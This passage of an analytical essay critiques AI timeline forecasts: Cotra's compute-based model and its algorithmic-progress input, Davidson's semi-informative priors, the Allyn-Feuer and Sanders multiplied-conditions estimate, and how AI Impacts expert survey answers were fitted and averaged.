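Spending made the largest difference. The 2.5 years is an average that allows for slower growth after 2040. The questions do not match exactly, because the superforecasters gave retail chip prices and their answer on algorithms was about a single image-recognition benchmark.

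Even so, by 2023 Epoch AI's estimates of both FLOP per dollar and the cost of the largest training run had already passed what the superforecasters expected for 2024, although they had made their forecasts after Cotra and for an earlier date. Cotra's $1 billion was still far above the cost of the largest run Epoch had identified by then. The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on the rate of algorithmic progress, but their estimate was also too slow compared with Epoch's analysis of past data, which found that the computing requirement halved every nine months.

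The superforecasters did not believe the model. With their inputs it gave a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but their own median answer was 3.75%. On a separate question with the same threshold, 15% world growth in a year, they gave 3% by 2100, which is inconsistent because the probability should not be lower for a later date. They also gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. The difference between TAI and AGI matters for grading Cotra's forecast, because people often treat it as one about AGI. If capable AI arrives long before explosive growth does, a median of 2050 for TAI could still turn out to be reasonable.

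### The input that went wrong

Alexander reads the forecast as one about AGI and says its conclusion was about twenty years too late. To explain the error, he relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The measured figure is the product of 3.6-fold growth in physical computation and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Their estimates of spending and prices were fairly close, although they did not account for training runs getting longer. They expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by roughly 30% a year, but the measured gain was 200%.

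Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's measurement that the computation needed to match AlexNet on image recognition halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for TAI because she reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for TAI, which might also require progress on several separate problems. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

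Cotra's adjustment was in the wrong direction, but it accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the error, measured in logarithms. The rest was already in the data, since a halving every 16 months is a gain of 1.7-fold a year, still far below threefold. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, and that there was much more room for improvement at the frontier.

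In the worked example, if algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, the medium-horizon requirement in 2025 would have been 1.2 × 10³² FLOP and the shortfall about 300,000-fold. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would close that gap in a little over five years, in 2030. But by then algorithms would have reduced the requirement about 85,000-fold, and Cotra capped the reduction at a thousandfold, a limit that threefold annual gains would reach by 2026. Updating the growth rate without removing the cap would therefore give a much later date.

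Cotra used single values for these trends, as Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research pointed out in 2022. Her probability distribution therefore reflects uncertainty about the requirement but not about the pace of progress. This made the 8% chance by 2030 too low even on the evidence of the time, because anyone unsure whether algorithms were improving by 30% or 100% a year should have given early dates more weight.

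Events have tested the FLOP requirement much less. Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But he conflates the length of the tasks a trained system can complete with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed for feedback during training. Training that consists largely of predicting the next word has produced systems that can work for hours, which if anything suggests that short-horizon training can achieve more than Cotra assumed.

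Alexander also thinks the choice of anchor hardly matters, because the high and low ones cancel out in the average. They do with Cotra's weights, but switching from the short-horizon to the long-horizon network would multiply the median requirement by ten million. Even with growth of 10.7-fold a year, meeting the higher requirement would take about seven more years.

### Davidson's model and GATE

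Cotra assumes that algorithms improve at a fixed rate regardless of what AI can do. Davidson's 2023 framework for Open Philanthropy keeps her method of estimating the compute required but allows for AI speeding up its own development. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to perform all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to perform 20% of them.

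As training runs grow, AI automates more tasks and adds to the supply of research labour. Research makes software more efficient, which increases effective compute and lets AI automate still more tasks, though each gain in efficiency takes more effort than the last. With Cotra's inputs, this loop brings the median forward by about ten years. Alexander says it moves from 2053 to 2043, while the AI Futures Project gives the model's original date as 2040.

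GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, combines the same kind of compute requirement with a similar account of automation. With median inputs, it gives a date of 2034. Davidson's model also gives earlier dates with newer data, in the late 2020s or early 2030s according to the AI Futures Project and in 2030 in Crox's version. Crox's date is earlier partly because of faster trends. He also reduced the amount of computation AGI would need, because AI already seemed able to automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks.

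Models with the same basic structure have produced medians from 2030 to 2090, depending mainly on the inputs. This makes the structure itself almost impossible to refute, since a forecaster can find inputs that produce a favourite date. But a particular set of inputs can be tested, and within a few years people could see that both Cotra's and the superforecasters' inputs were wrong.

### Can hardware and algorithms be measured separately?

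Alexander says that improvement in AI since 2020 has come from computing power. But by the growth rates he quotes, algorithms contributed almost half, because their threefold gain is 46% of the total 10.7-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. This division assumes that researchers can measure the two factors independently.

Researchers can measure physical computation, at least in principle, by counting chips, hours and operations. They can't count algorithmic progress directly, and estimates of it vary with the test and the scale. When a method's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, people get the full gain only if they have enough hardware. The gain then comes from both algorithms and hardware, and crediting it all to algorithms is a convention.

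Researchers also need hardware for their experiments, so Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as driven by investment in compute. They use the model to study AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The time horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. A hardware slowdown would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. The derivation assumes that AI could not keep improving its own software without more hardware.

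The steady trends of those years fit two explanations equally well. Algorithms might improve threefold a year regardless of hardware, as in Cotra's model, or they might do so *because* computation grows 3.6-fold a year. The two explanations predict different outcomes only if one of the trends changes.

Suppose the growth of physical computation slowed to 1.9-fold a year, half its former rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow 5.7-fold a year, and the 300,000-fold shortfall in the worked example would close in about seven years. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, effective compute would grow only 3.3-fold a year, and closing the gap would take almost eleven years. A forecaster therefore needs a view about what drives algorithmic progress as well as a measurement of its past rate. In Cotra's model, that view matters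 most after about 2040, when spending reaches its ceiling and the growth of computation falls sharply.

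## Two arguments for low probabilities: past failures and multiplied conditions

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, published two years before the compute-based model, Davidson (2021) tried to forecast AGI without any view about what drives progress in AI. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI still did not exist. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

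### Sixty-four failures

Davidson started from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. For someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of $N$ days, the rule gives a chance of $(N+1)/(N+2)$. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the estimate never reaches 0% or 100%.

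If each year of AI research counts as one trial at building AGI, 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance within 16 years. But the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial. The ten-year chance from 1956 would be 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

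Davidson's generalised rule replaces the initial 50% with a "first-trial probability", written $1/\gamma$. After $n$ failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma+n/\alpha}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. After 100 failures, an estimate that started at 1/100 drops to 1/200 if $\alpha$ is 1, but only to 1/110 if $\alpha$ is 10. Davidson mostly used $\alpha=1$. Laplace's rule is the special case with $\gamma=2$ and $\alpha=1$.

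With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364. The chance that all of the next 16 years fail is

$$\frac{363}{364}\times\frac{364}{365}\times\cdots\times\frac{378}{379}=\frac{363}{379}\approx 0.958,$$

which leaves about a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

The failures contribute very little to this low figure. They reduce the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, and the same rule would have given AGI just a 5% chance of arriving in the first sixteen years of research. Even Laplace's absurdly optimistic starting assumption leads to only 20% after the failures are counted. To get below 5%, a forecaster needs a first-trial probability under about 1/240, and so must have expected AGI to be very hard before anyone had tried. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* therefore concludes that the failures up to 2020 don't justify going below 5%.

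### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four groups of other achievements.

| Comparison | Evidence | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | two cases, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | below 1/130 | some |
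| Other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | higher values would predict too many breakthroughs per decade | below 1/100 | little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | an open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of resolution each year | about 1/170 | least |

A value of 1/300 gives a field a 25% chance of success within a century. Davidson considered values from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036, and called all the supporting arguments fairly weak. This value is the most important number in the forecast and the one the evidence constrains least. The list of 11 successes is biased because it leaves out the fields that failed, though the cautious figure is meant to allow for this. Reviewers suggested less encouraging comparisons, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold.

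### What counts as a trial

Counting calendar years ignores how quickly AI research has grown. Davidson's second version therefore counts every 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. The number of researchers in a typical field grows about 4.3% a year, while Davidson's preferred source suggested 11% for AI. At that pace, one year of AI research contains about as many trials as 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 past years then count as about 159 failures, which lowers the estimate, but the next 16 years contain about 40 more trials. The resulting probability is 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

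A third version counts 1% increases in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. It gives 15%, because Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and spending on the largest training run to rise from about $5 million to between $100 million and $100 billion.

Davidson's central estimate combines these versions and gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The low settings give 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, and the high settings give 18% and 35%. Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the framework, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), puts the 10th percentile at about 2044 and the median after 2100.

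A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the guide, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the approach "useless", arguing that AI research had no clear-cut first trial and that the chance of success on such a trial would have little to do with the chance on later ones. Davidson agrees that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. To see how much this matters, he modelled AGI as several separate achievements, all necessary. The yearly chance then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly falls. If the chance of success within the first century stays at 25%, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moves from the early years to later ones.

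This reply works only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing. A forecaster who knows that several are missing, and treats them as independent, gets a much lower probability. Applying Laplace's rule to each achievement, Davidson gets 20% by 2036 with one missing, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. The 0.8% would be the same even if researchers had already completed 997 other achievements, because under independence those successes are no evidence about the last three.

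The framework also excludes everything known about how capable AI has become. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By now it probably makes them too low. If AGI still does not exist at the end of 2026, the calendar-year version has six more failures and only ten trials left, so its chance by 2036 drops to 10/379, or 2.6%. The person in isolation would have grown slightly more pessimistic while AI systems were learning to do hours of skilled work. Davidson offered the 8% as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, so quoting it as an overall forecast misuses it.

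### Adding "impossible" as a hypothesis

Davidson's rule assigns zero probability to AGI never arriving if the trials continue indefinitely. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that the first $n$ years all fail is $299/(299+n)$. This is still about 3% after 10,000 years, but it approaches zero as $n$ grows.

To allow for never, Davidson adds the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. If its probability starts at 10%, then after 64 failed years it is

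$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.90\times\frac{299}{363}}\approx 0.12.$$

The chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 3.7%. In Davidson's own test case, the probability that AGI is impossible rises from 20% to 23%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it rises from 20% to 67%, because someone who thought AGI was easy would be very surprised by the failures. Davidson found such large increases implausible and took them as a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities.

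The central estimate starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, which Davidson chose by intuition. Past failures should raise this to roughly 13% in the full mixture, because the versions that count researchers and computation assign those failures a lower probability. That is a small part of the 80% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2100. Most of the rest is the chance that AGI is possible but takes longer.

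In some of those worlds, AGI arrives so late that the outcome is hard to distinguish from never. In the researcher version, trials come quickly only while the field keeps growing. Davidson calculated that if the number of researchers levels off in 2100, there is a 28% to 41% chance that AGI takes more than a million years, even leaving out the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. The figure within that range depends on how much the field grows before 2100.

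### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed the conditions that would have to be met and gave each a probability that assumes the previous ones are met. The paper was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, and its estimate was much lower than the judges' probabilities, which ranged from about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and to require large-scale use of such systems by 2043.

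| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
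| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Seven of the ten probabilities are 60% or higher, yet the product is 0.4%. Ten equal probabilities would give the same product at about 58% each, and each would have to be 93% to reach even odds. Long chains also magnify small disagreements. Halving every chance of failure in the table, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, raises the product thirtyfold to 12%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that getting above 10% seems to require unreasonably high probabilities, but the ones that give 12% don't look unreasonable.

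The total is also low because the target is demanding. The same table gives a 60% chance that someone will have invented the algorithms by 2043. Also requiring fast learning and a low running cost reduces this to 3.8%, and the remaining conditions concern robots, mass production and disruptions. Many other forecasts, including Davidson's, cover only cognitive work and do not require mass deployment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also think AGI is likely eventually and give it much higher probabilities after 2043, so their argument does not support the claim that it will never arrive.

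### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster splits an event into many stages and gives each a moderate probability without fully imagining that the earlier ones have succeeded. The forecaster also overlooks ways of reaching the end without passing through every stage. In a well-known example from 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, based on a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. The stages were linked, because a candidate who survives three of them has probably shown some strength that will help in the fourth.

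An invented example shows how much such links can matter. A forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of five technical conditions has a 90% chance of being met, and if it is hard, each has a 20% chance. Each condition therefore has a 55% chance overall, and multiplying 55% by itself five times gives 5%. But the chance of meeting all five is about 30%, nearly all of it from the possibility that AGI is easy. The correct probabilities to multiply are 55%, 77%, 87%, 89% and 90%, because each condition met makes it more likely that AGI is easy.

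Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this danger, writing that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their probabilities are conditional. For example, they assume that a world on track for AGI builds chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does. They also point out that success at one stage can make a later one harder. A country that sees a rival inventing AGI may go to war, and frightened governments may regulate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore set the risks of war and regulation higher than they otherwise would have.

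This is a good answer for the disruptions but a weaker one for the technical conditions. The 60% for robots is already conditional on AGI that learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour. Many such systems could work on robotics, so 60% seems low unless they arrive close to the deadline. Sanders gives a similar reason for the 40% on learning speed, arguing that AGI invented in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every human job. That is reasonable, but it means several factors are low for the same reason, that AGI may be invented late. Early invention would raise them all, so a forecaster could handle this dependence better by first giving probabilities for the date of invention and then estimating the later conditions for each date.

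Critics also objected that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Very efficient algorithms, for instance, would reduce both the running cost and the number of chips needed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps don't assume any particular design, except that AGI will run on silicon transistors. Their 16% for running cost does allow for a wide range of software. They give an 80% chance that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the computation of a brain.

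That range is centred on an unusually high estimate of the brain's speed, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPS, which is at least 100,000 times Cotra's. At Cotra's revised price for 2025, $25 buys about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS for an hour. This is more than Cotra's estimate for the brain, but the higher estimate requires 4,000 to 40,000 times as much as $25 buys. Raising the probability of this condition from 16% to 90% would bring the total only to 2.2%, so the low forecast does not depend on the brain estimate alone.

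### What has happened since 2023

Progress since 2023 bears most directly on the first three conditions. The 60% for the algorithms looks low now that AI systems complete hours of skilled work. The 40% for learning speed assumed that many skills take people years of practice, in which each attempt depends on feedback from the one before. Language models have acquired many office skills without such practice, mostly by learning from huge amounts of text in parallel. The original worry applies better to physical skills. Sanders's example was self-driving cars, whose developers had to collect expensive experience on real roads because simulations were imperfect.

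Epoch AI measured a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is relevant to running costs even though it concerns the computation needed for training. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to become at most about a hundred times more efficient within 15 years, so most of any larger saving would have to come from software. The large clusters that AI companies have built are slight evidence that the chip condition will be met. But according to the forecast, the number of silicon wafers needed could be anywhere from about 100,000, which would be easy to make, to a billion, which would be nearly impossible.

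The disruption factors have barely been tested, because each covers the whole period to 2043. If the risk is constant, a 70% chance of avoiding a derailing war for twenty years equals about a 98% chance each year. So a few years without such a war are almost no evidence that 70% was too low.

The 0.4% forecast is unusually easy to refute. If transformative AGI arrived by 2043, the outcome would favour a forecaster who had said 45% over Allyn-Feuer and Sanders by more than 100 to 1, but if it did not, the outcome would favour Allyn-Feuer and Sanders by only 1.8 to 1. Against a forecaster who had said 10%, the ratios would be 25 to 1 and 1.1 to 1. Under the practical rule of treating events below 1% as ruled out, transformative AGI in 2042 would refute their forecast, whereas AGI in 2036 would not refute Davidson's 8%.

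## Surveys of experts and what their medians hide

Davidson, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders all published their arithmetic, so critics could dispute each number. Researchers who answer a survey usually give only a few figures, and the organisers decide how to turn them into a forecast. In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, in what was then the largest survey of its kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined answers give a 50% chance by 2047 that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but don't reach a 50% chance for every *occupation* until 2116.

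AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, and 15% of the people reached took part. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer, and they expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than the others. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method therefore suggests that a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

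### Two targets and two ways of asking

Each respondent saw only one of the survey's two definitions of human-level AI. In the first, "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the second, machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. Under both definitions, respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The question about tasks received 1,714 answers, and the one about occupations received 774.

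AI Impacts also randomly assigned respondents to one of two question forms. Half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years for tasks, or 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency. The table shows the median answers before any processing, taken from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis that AI Impacts published.

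| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The upper and lower halves of the table describe different curves, which shows that the form of the question affected the answers. People who had to name a year put the 50% chance for all tasks 20 years away, while people who had to give a probability reached 50% only at 40 years. After AI Impacts processed the answers, the two estimates were 17 and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057.

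The same thing happened with retail sales, a single, familiar job. Of the respondents asked for the year by which it had a 50% chance of being automated, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. But when others were asked for the probability that it would be automated by 2043, their median answer was only 50%. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had found the same effect, and Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gives more accurate answers. They gave the two equal weight, which is a reasonable compromise, though neither group gave the resulting date of 2047.

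The gap between tasks and occupations is larger and harder to justify. Respondents put the date for occupations about 70 years after the date for tasks. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier.

Several differences between the questions might have contributed to the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This assumption can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The mean probability for twenty years ahead was 35% for tasks and 12% for occupations. For the assumption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have to think a major disruption within twenty years was at least about 65% likely.

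The order of the questions might matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, most commonly in computer and mathematical work. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate could make people more careful, or it could make them forget that machines might by then be doing AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, favours the second reading. He asks whether respondents really expect AI to do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations while the world stays normal, and suspects that they chose not to think about it too hard.

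### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three points on a cumulative distribution, and AI Impacts drew a curve through or near them. It used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and eventually rise to 100%. It then averaged the heights of all the curves in each year. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$'s curve gives for year $t$, the combined forecast is

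$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t).$$

This average reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047 for tasks, and 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116 for occupations. So 2047 is the median of an averaged curve, not necessarily the date the middle respondent would give.

A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that some of the fits were very bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

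AI Impacts had chosen each curve to minimise the squared differences between probabilities, as in the Brier score. On that measure, the difference between 90% and 99.98% is small. The method often matched two points and gave almost no weight to the third. A logarithmic measure avoids the worst cases. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

Replacing the gamma curves hardly changed the combined forecast, so the use of gamma distributions is not a good reason to dismiss the 2047 date. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the original fits were extremely poor but that most were acceptable. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why replacing the curves had so little effect.

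### Averaging the researchers

The choice of average matters more. Suppose five researchers give probabilities of 0%, 0%, 5%, 50% and 95% for the same year. Their mean is 30% and their median is 5%. The real answers about occupations look roughly like this for 2040 and 2060, when most of the curves are very low but a minority are high. For 2080 and 2100 they form two clusters, near 0% and near 100%. The mean then falls between the clusters, at a probability that few people hold, and the median can jump from one cluster to the other if a few people change their answers.

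Adamczewski used the median, mainly for convenience. The respondents who give at least a 50% chance by a given year are those whose own 50% year is that year or earlier. The median curve therefore reaches 50% at the median of the respondents' 50% years, so taking the median of the probabilities gives the same year as taking the median of the years. Means don't have this property. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the change was an improvement.

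Another candidate was the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean is 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. However, a single forecast of 0% reduces the geometric mean to zero, and many respondents had written 0% or 100%. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gave roughly the same result as the geometric mean did after every forecast was limited to the range from 10% to 90%. This is a drastic correction, since half the respondents had been asked for the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

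Adamczewski also combined the two targets, with equal weight, on the grounds that they are two descriptions of nearly the same event.

| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations instead of the published 2116. The even-odds year moves from 2047 to 2073 mostly because the combined forecast includes the answers about occupations. More surprisingly, the 80% year, 2103, is earlier than it was for either target under the old method, because the median does not depend on how late the latest answers are.

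Combining the targets into a single figure would at least prevent people from choosing the date they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cited the survey and found that seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both. But if tasks and occupations are different events, the combined date, 2073, isn't a forecast of either, and it mixes answers that assume no disruption with answers that don't.

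The disagreement among respondents matters at least as much as any of these medians. In Adamczewski's analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. A band containing the middle 95% of the respondents' probability curves would cover almost the entire graph.

The published graphs show a much narrower band around the average, which measures how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers rather than how much researchers disagree. That band shrank between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, though opinions had not converged. Respondents may underestimate the disagreement. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view of the date differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and 10% answered "a lot".

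### Four surveys since 2016

AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions in four surveys. The even-odds year for all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. For all occupations, it was 2136, then 2164, then 2116. The date for tasks moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier in little more than a year. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals, but respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

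It is less clear how the news led the researchers to the new date. Both surveys also asked about 32 specific tasks. The dates for these moved earlier by only one year on average, and eleven moved later. If respondents had based their date for all tasks on their dates for individual tasks, they would probably have changed it less.

The latest survey in the series, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher had expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in the same month that the survey results came out. The survey is a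 good record of what researchers thought at the end of 2024, but it probably isn't a good guide to what they think now.

### Three ways to record "never"

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts for the years by which human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Respondents could answer "never" for each probability. Of 170 respondents, 2 did so for 10%, 7 for 50% and 28 for 90%.

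Ticking "never" for the 90% date means that the chance of human-level AI arriving will never reach 90%. The respondent therefore sees a more than 10% chance that it never arrives, but doesn't necessarily rule it out. Read this way, about 16% of respondents put the chance that it never arrives above 10%, 4% put it above 50%, and 1% put it above 90%.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, which therefore describe only the people who named a date. A median can include these answers by treating "never" as later than any year, though an ordinary mean cannot. On the 90% question, 142 of the 170 respondents named a year. Including the other 28 would move the median from the year by which 50% of those 142 dates fall to the year by which 60% do.

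The AI Impacts survey had no box for "never", and some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" where it asked for a number of years. AI Impacts recorded these answers as 100,000,000 years, which greatly inflates the mean but barely changes the median. For a 90% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 100 years and the mean was about a million. Four answers of "never" among roughly 390 people would produce that mean. For all tasks, the median was 50 years and the mean was 457,000, which about four such answers among 860 would produce.

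Apparently no more than about 1% of these respondents wrote "never" for the 90% date, compared with 16% in the earlier survey. The two surveys were a decade apart, defined the event differently and reached different people. But a good part of the difference is probably due to the earlier survey's visible "never" box, since few people will type a word into a space meant for a number.

Respondents who had to give a probability for a fixed year could express "never" only by answering 0%. But someone who expected full automation in 2080 could also answer 0% for the next 50 years. At least 15% of those asked about occupations answered 0% for 50 years, and at least half answered 0% for 10 years.

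The effect of 0% answers on the result depends on how many respondents give them. If a fifth of respondents give 0% and the rest give 100%, the mean is 80% and the median is 100%, so the median doesn't reflect the minority who gave 0%. If three fifths give 0% and the rest give 100%, the mean is 40% and the median is 0%, so the median doesn't reflect the optimists.

Averaging probabilities, as AI Impacts did, is better in this respect, since each sceptic lowers the curve by no more than their share of the sample. But each gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so a respondent who meant "never" is counted as expecting AI at some remote date. The 80% year of 2843 for occupations is probably due largely to such respondents, so it should not be read as a literal forecast.

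### An 80% chance and a date "if so"

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids these problems by asking for the chance of arrival and the date separately. The experts' median answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive, even odds that it does so by 2050. Together, these give an overall chance of about 40% by 2050. The overall chance rises to about 60% by 2065, and a straight line between the two points reaches 50% in about 2057. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, whose median answers were 80% and 2047, which give an overall chance of about 40% by 2047.

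Multiplying the medians of separate answers can give a misleading result, as an invented example shows. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 100%. If it does arrive before 2100, they put the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 50%, 20% and 90%, in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 16% and 90%, and the median of those is 30%.

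If the same conditional chances belonged to different people, so that the three experts had 20%, 90% and 50%, the two medians would not change, but the overall chances would be 12%, 72% and 50%, with a median of 50%. It is impossible to tell from published medians which case applies. The Forecasting Research Institute could find out by multiplying each panelist's answers together and then taking the median. Until someone does that, 2057 is best read as some time in the 2050s, probably the later part.

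### What reasons the respondents have

A forecaster such as Cotra can say which inputs led to a date. The AI Impacts survey took about 15 minutes, and its questions about dates asked only for numbers. Respondents may well have had good reasons for their answers, since they knew the field, although half had worked in their own area of it for five years or less. But nobody can tell from the answers how many had a model in mind and how many picked a round number.

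AI Impacts also asked how much slower progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought that a slower fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less research effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. The differences were fairly small, though, and many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misunderstood the question.

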